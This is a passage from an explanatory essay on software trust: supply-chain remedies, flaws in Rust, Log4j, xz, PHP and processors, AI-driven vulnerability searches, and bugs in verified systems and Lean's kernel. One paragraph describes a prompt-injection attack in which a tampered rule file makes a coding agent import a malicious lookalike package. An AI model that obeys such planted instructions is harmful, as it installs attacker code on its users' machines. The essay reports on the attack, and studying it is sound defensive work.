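The researchers then gave the models detailed requirements, including 21 settings for Tomcat and seven for MongoDB, a database. These came from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) benchmarks, which are recommended configurations. One requirement gave the exact permissions for Tomcat's log folder. Only four models produced usable roles for both programs. The researchers deployed the roles on isolated machines and scanned the result. Claude Opus 4 met 95% of the Tomcat requirements and all of the MongoDB ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro met 38%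 and 86%.

The best role written by a person met 24% of the Tomcat requirements, but its author had not received the list of requirements. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of precise instructions than about whether models or people configure servers better. Some of the failed roles contained syntax errors, which an agent with a test machine might have found and fixed.

### What the remedies still trust

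Developers can record the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, in a lock file. Later installations then use the same versions, which protects the program from malicious updates published afterwards. But if a model invented a package name that an attacker had already registered, the lock file will record the attacker's package, and later installations will keep using it. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a lock file also delays security fixes until someone updates it.

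Developers can instead fix, or "pin", the versions of only the packages they import directly. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) tested this in *Pinning Is Futile* by simulating a year of npm updates. Pinning increased exposure to malicious updates for projects with at least 498 dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects in their data. npm can still update the indirect dependencies. Pins also make conflicts between version requirements more likely, which npm handles by installing several versions of the same package.

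A tool can check whether each package exists before installing it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) introduces one for models that run on a developer's own computer. It looks up each name on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge the package from its name and registry record. In tests with 300 prompts, some designed to provoke invented package names, 76% of runs produced code without invented packages. Because the tool did the lookups, this result is little evidence of what the models would do with access to the registry themselves. A lookup alone can't distinguish a legitimate package from one an attacker has registered, so the developer still has to trust the registry's records and the classifier.

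Checking versions against a database of known flaws has a similar limit. Robinson and colleagues found that developers took almost five years on average to fix a flaw after publishing the first version that contained it. During most of that time, a database lookup would probably have found nothing wrong.

Written instructions take less effort, but they depend on the model having the information it needs to follow them. OpenSSF's sample instructions tell assistants not to add dependencies that "may be malicious or hallucinated" and to prefer the latest stable release, but a model without access to a registry can't determine which release is the latest. OpenSSF based its instructions on expert opinion and published research, not on its own tests.

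Wang and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told models to avoid versions with known flaws. It lowered the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers looked up safer versions and listed them in the prompt, the share fell to between 11% and 28%, depending on the model. Cases remained partly because some libraries had no release without a known flaw, and partly because models added libraries that were not on the list.

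Attackers can also target an agent's instructions. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, a 2026 paper, describes how someone who can change an agent's instruction file could make the agent import a malicious package called `numpy_hl` instead of `numpy`, a widely used mathematics library.

A more ambitious proposal is to let AI systems choose only from packages that people have reviewed. In *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, Enyedi (2026) describes a registry with four stages of approval:

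1. Automated checks examine the package's dependencies and confirm that its published files come from the stated source code.
2. Human reviewers read the sensitive parts of the code and consider how someone could abuse it.
3. The registry runs the package in an isolated environment to see whether it behaves as expected.
4. The registry publishes the package with a signed record of its origin, a description of its contract and a rating that shows how thorough the review was.

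An AI system restricted to packages from this registry could not install an invented one. Enyedi does not measure how well the scheme would work or what it would cost. Reviewing all of npm's roughly four million packages would be impractical, but a small registry could still help a great deal because programs rely heavily on the same few packages. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2019 that vetting the 300 most influential npm packages would halve the risk from malicious code.

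Users of a certified registry would have to trust its reviewers, the service that builds the packages and the system that signs them. Reviewers can miss a well-hidden back door like the one in xz, and a test in an isolated environment will not reveal code that stays inactive there. Even a flawless package would depend on a compiler, a runtime and a kernel that the registry had not reviewed.

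## Flaws found in operating systems, compilers and libraries

Engineers review kernels, compilers and popular libraries far more thoroughly than most of the programs that depend on them, but they still find serious flaws. Each of the five cases below undermined correct programs in a different way. In most cases, someone who reviewed only the program could not have noticed the flaw.

### Rust's promise about Windows commands

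Programs often start other programs and pass them arguments, such as the name of a file to convert. In Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, programs can do this with the standard library's `Command` type. Its documentation stated that the new program would receive each argument unchanged and that no shell (a program that interprets typed commands) would evaluate it. A careful programmer could therefore pass a user's text as an argument without cleaning it first.

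Linux passes arguments to a program as a list, but Windows passes a single line of text that each program splits up itself. Most programs split it by the same rules, and Rust's library escaped special characters to suit those rules. Windows runs batch files (scripts of commands) through `cmd.exe`, which follows different rules, so an attacker who controlled an argument to a batch file could run other commands on the machine. The flaw, CVE-2024-24576, received the maximum severity score of 10.

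Rust's developers could not find a method that escaped batch file arguments correctly in every case. Since version 1.77.2, released in April 2024, the standard library has returned an error when it can't pass an argument safely. That fix overlooked batch files whose names end in spaces or full stops, and a second fix followed in September.

A reviewer who compared the program with the documentation would have approved it. An attack test on Windows could have exposed the flaw, but only if the tester thought to try a batch file. No test on Linux could have exposed it.

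### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library that writes messages to a program's log. From 2013, it also replaced certain expressions in those messages with values it looked up, and one kind of lookup could load code from another computer. Attackers only had to get such an expression into something the program logged, such as a user name. Programmers who used Log4j had assumed that text sent to a log stays text. The flaw became public in December 2021 as Log4Shell.

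The lookups were a documented feature, so a reviewer who had studied Log4j's manual could in principle have seen the danger. But few people would expect a logging call to download code, and many did not know that their programs used Log4j. Google's Open Source Insights team found over 35,000 affected packages, about 8% of the total, in Maven Central, the main Java package registry. More than 80% of them depended on Log4j indirectly, through other packages.

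Removing line breaks, the usual defence against log injection, made no difference. The first fix was incomplete, and the next release removed lookups from messages altogether.

### A library that sshd's authors never chose

The xz back door reached the login program sshd through another library, libsystemd. OpenSSH, the project that develops sshd, used neither library, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributors had added a small patch so that sshd could tell systemd, which manages a machine's services, that it was ready. To send that message, the patched sshd loaded all of libsystemd, systemd's general-purpose library, which in turn loaded xz.

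OpenSSH's developers assumed that no code loaded into sshd was malicious. Reviewers of OpenSSH's source would have found no mention of xz, and even reviewers of xz's public repository would have missed part of the attack. The attacker hid machine code in files that looked like test data, but the instructions that started its extraction were only in the release archives that distributors download. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, discovered the back door in March 2024.

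### Processors that run ahead of the check

To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. Suppose a program reads the entry at position `i` in a table only if `i` is less than the table's length. The processor may begin the read before finishing the comparison. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the result, but the read has already changed what is in the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can detect the change by timing its own memory accesses.

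Two attacks published in January 2018 used this effect. Spectre could make a program leak its own secrets even though every check in its source code was correct. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on most Intel processors of the time. The affected software relied on the processor's discarded work leaving no trace. Processor manuals specified the results of instructions but mostly did not cover what timing might reveal, so it is arguable whether the processors violated their specifications.

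No review of a program could have found Meltdown, because the program under attack contained no mistake. Kernel developers worked around it by unmapping most of the kernel's memory while ordinary programs run. Reviewers have searched programs for code vulnerable to Spectre since 2018, but had no reason to do so earlier. In 2019, Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google concluded that no known software-only defence against Spectre was complete.

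### A PHP flaw that needs no program

PHP, a language that many websites run on, limits how much memory each request can use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a request that hit this limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished internal data that PHP later treated as valid. In one common setup of the Apache web server, an attacker could trigger this without logging in and before any of the website's own code ran. Researchers showed that an attacker could take control of PHP in that setup with default settings.

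If the upload function were written in PHP on such a server, an attacker could bypass it without calling it. The function's author would have assumed only that the runtime was sound when the program started, and no review of the program could have shown that this assumption was false.

In 2024, a PHP developer saw the first signs of the problem while fixing an issue reported by an outside audit, but nobody found a concrete way to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes. Each had a drawback, such as breaking extensions that other people maintain, and because the team worked by consensus, the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same root cause, and another security firm, Wiz, reported it within two weeks.

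PHP released the fix on 21 October, a day after the flaws' CVE numbers leaked. CircleID's *PHP Releases Emergency Security Patches as Researchers Report Exploit Attempts* describes attempted attacks at about the same time. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that the incomplete October fix had left open.

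### Searching with Claude Mythos Preview

Calif and OpenAI found the PHP problem in a year when AI models became very good at this kind of search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic used a new model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software.

Anthropic put a project and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the software to test for them, and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy filtered out trivial findings, and human contractors checked the serious ones before Anthropic reported them.

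The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It combined two mistakes, one usually harmless and the other normally impossible to reach. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. In FreeBSD, the model found a way for someone without an account to take full control of a file server. On Linux, it found ways for an ordinary user to gain administrator rights.

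Heavy testing had not removed such flaws. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, contained one that was 16 years old. Anthropic says that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The line fails only if a frame has tens of thousands of separate parts, far more than the handful in a normal frame.

When Carlini and colleagues published their findings, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

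### Flaws that do not cause a crash

Most of those findings were memory errors, which are fairly easy to confirm because standard tools detect the invalid access. These tools don't detect logic bugs, in which the software breaks one of its own rules without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compared four ways of using a model to find them.

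The test set contained 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in the database SQLite, the image library image-png and the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the old source code and had to produce an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*). The researchers ran each method three times per bug. In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the code broke.

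| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: the model reads and tests the code as it sees fit | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof: the model tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for where the argument fails | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution: a solver works out which inputs reach a given result | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
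| Fuzzing, with checks that the model writes | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates what the method found. The model found those bugs by reading the code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

In code review, the model missed ten bugs when it had to infer the rule, but only one when it knew the rule. This suggests that missing contracts hinder AI reviewers as well as programmers, and that a library is easier to check when its rules are written down.

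Newer models found more bugs when reviewing code from the source alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models remember some of the old bugs (Antipov, 2026, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*), which may explain part of this gain.

### Checkers that accept unsafe programs

The researchers then used the two better methods on current software, including two programs whose job is to reject unsafe code.

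One of these was the verifier for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into a running Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The verifier analyses each program before it runs and should reject any that could reach memory outside its own area. The kernel's safety depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never accepts a program that breaks the rules.

*Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) describes a past flaw in one such checker. In 2016, the verifier began recording the smallest and largest possible values of each number. Processors can read the same bits as either a large positive number or a negative one, but the verifier kept only one range for both readings. After two comparisons, it could record that a number was 0 or 1 when the number was −8, and it would then accept a program that wrote outside its area of memory. In 2017,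 the kernel's developers gave each reading its own range.

Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 further ways in which the verifier was unsound. One, CVE-2026-98041, had existed since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. The verifier had applied a rule about 64-bit addresses to a 32-bit comparison. Developers have patched that flaw and received reports of the others, and Antipov says they have been issuing fixes over the past few months.

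The other checker was the Rust compiler, where Claude found several dozen failures. Rust programmers assume that code that compiles without the keyword `unsafe` can't use memory the program has already freed. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that does this. It takes a reference to an item in a nested array, but frees the inner array while still working out the item's position. The compiler had accepted such code since April 2019. Someone reported the problem publicly on 4 August 2026, and it was still open on 3 December, with a contributor working on a fix. About 178 similar problems were also open.

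A reviewer who relied on the compiler would miss this error, but a test could catch it. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and checks how they use memory, reports it immediately. Anthropic calls these findings bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Few programmers would write those five lines by accident, but a malicious contributor could use them to hide a memory error in code that looks safe.

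Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that a Microsoft team found memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, including some that safe code could trigger.

Two other findings resemble the race in the upload function, where an attacker swaps a folder for a link between the check and the write. In Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, an attacker could swap the firmware after the component checked it but before it loaded. In macOS, a race in a Finder helper program let any local user take ownership of system files. Developers have fixed both.

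### How many findings are real, and how many are fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals from its searches for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which cover many ordinary applications as well as kernels and libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of 2 November 2026, outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities and confirmed 6,009.

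That is a success rate of 94.2%, but it applies to only a sixth of the candidates. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the rate also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had published fixes for 629, or about one in eight.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, because it counts only those that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also attributes 442 published CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks using two of them. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet decided on the rest. Some of the service's reports reach maintainers without human review, at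 the projects' request, so the curl results are not a fair test of the 94.2% figure.

Checking suspected flaws takes longer than finding them, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human validation as the bottleneck. Repair can take even longer. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google found a flaw in firmware that most servers use, and that fixes may take months.

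### What a count of flaws can show

The claim that the verifier never accepts an unsafe program covers every possible program, so one counterexample refutes it. A security argument that relied on this claim for an affected version had a false premise, even if no attacker noticed the flaw. Over a hundred counterexamples also suggest that the problem came from more than one mistake.

But we can't tell from the count how many flaws are left, because the count depends so much on how hard people have looked. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Their software had not suddenly become several times worse. In the December study, the models found 316 bugs in the old versions of the four projects that were not among the 21 in the test set. Developers already knew about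 or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method works in principle for bugs. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

In an invented example, one search finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 are found by both, so the estimated total is 200. The searches have found 140 different flaws, which leaves about 60 undiscovered. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. AI models probably find the same kinds of flaw easy, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers increasingly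 find the same flaws. That could mean that few flaws are left, or only that the models are alike.

A count of flaws does not give the chance that a flaw affects a particular program, which the probability bound for a security result would need. A flaw affects a program's security only if the program runs on an affected version, an attacker can reach the faulty code, and the fault breaks the policy in question. The hundred eBPF flaws matter mainly where an attacker can already load eBPF programs, which many Linux systems do not allow ordinary users to do. By contrast, a single flaw in PHP's memory handling exposed many websites to anyone on the internet.

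Some flaws hardly matter in practice. Antithesis, a software-testing company, describes a bug that had been in SQLite since 2010. SQLite's developers never got it to occur naturally, so they had to add special code to trigger it before they could test the fix.

### Shrinking the trusted base or repairing it

Security specialists disagree about what easier discovery of flaws means for large trusted computing bases. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* discusses security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, code that a system doesn't need becomes that much more of a liability. Organisations could once put off removing such code for years because an attack on any given day was unlikely. On this view, they should now remove it quickly and obtain proof that the smaller system is the one running.

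Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the end, after a difficult transition in which attackers could have the advantage. Defenders can search their code for flaws before they release it. The researchers compare AI models to fuzzers, which became a standard way of making software safer despite early fears that they would help attackers.

The record so far supports their worry about the transition more than their long-term hope. Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, and fixes help only the people who install them. Attackers can also use a published fix to learn where the flaw was. Anthropic will shorten the time it gives maintainers before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027, because it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. VulnCheck's count of only two exploited flaws is reassuring, but it covers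 only known attacks, and most of the candidates have not yet been published.

Removing code would have helped in only some of the earlier cases. Few programs needed Log4j's lookups, and sshd did not need a compression library to report that it was ready. OpenSSH's developers have since changed sshd to send that message itself, without the systemd library. But PHP could not do without memory management, where the October flaw was, so its developers had to repair it. Cutting unused features is worthwhile whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage. The code that every program needs will have to become more reliable through testing, repair or proof.

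### AI-written code in the underlying software

AI models now write some of the patches. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a workaround with its reports where possible. The PHP Foundation uses AI to sort and check reports, but a person still works on every patch.

AI-written code has also reached the Linux kernel. In 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin revealed that a language model had written all of a patch he had contributed to version 6.15. The developer who accepted the patch said he had not known this. The kernel's guidelines now ask contributors to label AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" tag and require a person to take responsibility for it. Counting the tags could give only a minimum figure for AI-assisted changes, because earlier patches have no tag and contributors might omit it.

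In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines for around $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel, although on ordinary PCs it relied on the established compiler GCC for part of the job. Carlini did not present it as a replacement for GCC, and he wrote that he was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified.

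## What tests of formally verified programs found

Years before Carlini's experiment, programmers could use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Its main theorem is that if the compiler accepts a program and the program does nothing undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Testing verified programs like this is a good way to check the proof's assumptions, because if the proof is valid, any flaw that testers find must lie in one of them.

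### CompCert and ten other compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing CompCert and ten other C compilers. The researchers built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the number each version printed at the end. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which. This method works only if each program has one correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as the overflow that lets a compiler delete a safety check.

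They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This was the first such error they found in CompCert:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1. The code CompCert compiled returned 0, apparently because it compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part.

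Two other bugs came from the environment model. One kind of PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit. The proof was still valid for the modelled processor. No wrong program resulted, because the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

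Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimiser, though they found some in the optimiser of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to part of the front end, six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no further mistranslations. Csmith was designed mainly to test optimisers, which makes the lack of optimiser bugs more convincing. But the programs it generated contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so the tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles those.

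Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, listed everything the theorem leaves to trust, including in two extended versions of the compiler:

- the steps that read the C source, most of which have no proof, and the formal description of what C programs mean;
- the code that expands and prints the final assembly instructions;
- the assembler and linker, which come from another compiler such as GCC;
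- the conventions by which compiled code exchanges data with other libraries;
- the proof assistant Coq, the tool that translates CompCert from Coq into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler.

None of the known bugs was in the compiler's verified parts. Two were in the front end, and most were in the last stage, which prints assembly. That stage printed some rarely used instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. On four processor families, a mistake in the code for copying memory caused the compiler to produce incorrect programs without warning.

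Some false assumptions had not yet caused errors. The formal description of an instruction has to state which registers (the processor's small internal stores) the instruction overwrites, but for several instructions it left one out. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in that register, so its output was correct. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used the register, proved the optimisation correct, and still produced a compiler that generated faulty code.

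Monniaux and Boulmé found no case in which Coq or the translation into OCaml had led to an incorrect program, although researchers devote much effort to removing both from the trusted base. They would rather people tested the processor model against real processors. Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé thought CompCert's developers were very unlikely to exploit one by accident, and assumed they wouldn't do so on purpose. That assumption is weaker when the author of a proof is unknown or is an AI system.

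### Three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when some crash or the network loses messages. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail.

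They found 16 bugs. The "shim layer" in the table is the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Many of the shim-layer bugs were ordinary mistakes about the operating system. Verdi's server was written as if one call to `recv`, which reads from the network, would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. It also separated commands by line breaks without checking whether a client's text contained any, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. When the server restarted after a crash, it treated any failure to open its saved data as proof that there was none, so a temporary shortage of memory could make it answer requests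 as if it had no earlier data.

Chapar used UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, but the algorithm it implemented required a reliable network. A duplicated packet could make an old value overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers correctly replied that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the proof, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

One bug in the table occurred while verified code was running. A Verdi function that lists the updates a slow server has missed calls itself once for each update. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory, which keeps track of unfinished calls, and the server crashed. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it needs. Fonseca and colleagues counted this as a shim-layer bug because the failure occurred in the runtime.

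The specification bug in IronFleet is disputed. Networks can deliver a request twice, and IronFleet contained code to ignore the second copy. The researchers disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification never required each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers knew this and didn't regard it as a bug, since they defined the guarantee differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify the limit. In Chapar, a check in a sample client program could never fail because it tested a condition already known to be true at that point.

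The most alarming bugs were in IronFleet's tools. Its build program, NuBuild, ran the verifier and read its messages. If the prover crashed, the verifier first reported that it had found no errors and then, in a second message, that the prover had died. NuBuild stopped reading after the first message. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash on startup, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. Together, these bugs meant that NuBuild could approve any program, including one that asserted something false. The developers fixed NuBuild to check for the second message first.

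Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems during a study of more than eight months and found none. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs among 555. The unverified systems have far more features and users, so the totals aren't comparable, but the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive.

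The researchers concluded that the dangerous part of the trusted base is small, often a few hundred lines where verified code meets other software. Their tests of those places detected 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they deliberately excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so the study shows that the connecting code is often wrong but can't show that the rest of the trusted base is reliable.

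### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of the seL4 kernel publish their assumptions so that reviewers know where to look. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and related pages list the following:

- **Assembly code.** The short handwritten parts of the kernel are correct.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a consistent starting state. The proof begins after that.
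- **Machine interface.** The functions that manage the processor's cache and its store of recent address translations work correctly and don't otherwise affect the kernel.
- **Hardware.** The processor works as advertised.
- **Direct memory access.** Some devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. An unrestricted device of this kind could overwrite the kernel.

The hardware assumption is less precise than it looks, since even processors open to the Meltdown attack arguably worked as advertised.

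The first proof, from 2009, also assumed that the compiler was correct. The seL4 developers say users no longer have to trust the compiler or linker, because further proofs connect the source code to the machine code. People have carefully reviewed the remaining unverified parts, and the developers say future proofs could in principle cover them.

Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would leave a gap. The two projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that both make the same assumptions about the meaning of C. Heiser considers it safer to compile the kernel with the ordinary compiler GCC and then prove that the machine code matches the source.

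### lean-zip, a program that AI agents wrote and proved

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. In 2026, ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and to prove theorems about it. One of the main theorems states that for any data *d* smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte), and any compression level,

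decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

One of lean-zip's proofs guarantees that compressing and then decompressing data loses nothing. It doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a file that `compress` didn't produce. The guarantee would also hold for a library that returned all data unchanged, without compressing it. lean-zip also has proofs about parts of the compression method, and it passed a conventional test suite.

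*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test of a program proved correct in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, wouldn't know about the proofs and give up early. He also removed an optional connection to the original C library. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using tools that detect invalid memory access, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on past zlib flaws. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

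Claude found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find a way to crash lean-zip through its ZIP archive reader, which none of lean-zip's theorems covered. Each archive records the size of its compressed contents. lean-zip passed this number to the function that reads the file without comparing it with the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory and stop. The standard `unzip` program checks the number first.

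The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for a header. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If an archive gives the largest possible size, *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps round to 23. The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, not even enough for the header, and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space. Whatever it reads overwrites neighbouring memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and any program that let an attacker choose the size of a read could trigger it. Lean's developers had a fix under review when the post appeared.

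Both bugs begin with a stated size that the archive reader doesn't check. If the reader had compared it with the size of the file, neither attack would have worked against lean-zip, although the runtime would still have been faulty. A proof about the archive reader could have protected lean-zip from a runtime defect that its authors didn't know about.

The result for the application code is good, but it isn't strong evidence for the theorem. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, which explains much of the result. The tools checked mainly for crashes and invalid memory access, whereas the theorem concerns whether decompression restores the original data. A direct test of the theorem would compress and decompress many files and compare the results with the originals.

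### False proofs that Lean accepted

The lean-zip theorems also depend on Lean's kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. (It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't use a number as text. If the kernel accepts one expression with the wrong type, someone may be able to use it to prove a contradiction, and they could then prove any statement.

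On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, is false. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a flaw in Lean's kernel. In an August security notice, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) explains that in certain complex type definitions, the kernel failed to check expressions that take a field from a structure. It accepted them even when the value belonged to a different structure. Brossard used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1.

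Lean has a command that lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem. For Brossard's false theorem it listed none, so a user who ran this check would have seen nothing wrong. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get a malicious program to run inside Lean while it was building the project, for instance by hiding the program in a dependency.

The forged Collatz proof also passed an older version of Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same flaw, but according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the proof used a second, unrelated bug that Nanoda's developers had fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar, who had used an AI model, thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug.

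Lean fixed the flaw in version 4.32.2, dated 28 July (Lean release notes, 2026). According to the notes, an attacker could exploit it even when the user checked the proof with comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources. Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That flaw didn't affect comparator. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this will keep happening.

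In September, the security firm Trail of Bits found a different problem, again with the help of GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes the problem, which is in a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an extremely high position, Lean's mathematical definition of the function gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The firm used both results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction.

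The kernel worked correctly in this case. The false proof used `native_decide`, an option that accepts answers from compiled code and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. A user who checked Lean's list of axioms would have seen that the proof relied on the compiler. However, the mismatch also matters for programs whose proofs never use that option, because a theorem about a Lean program concerns its mathematical definition, while users run the compiled version. Up to version 4.33.1, a program with a valid proof could still have behaved differently from its definition, although only at positions that few real programs would use.

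### Valid proofs of the wrong program

A zkVM's proof that a program ran correctly has a similar gap, because it covers only the compiled program. If the compiler mistranslates the source, the zkVM produces a valid proof of the wrong calculation.

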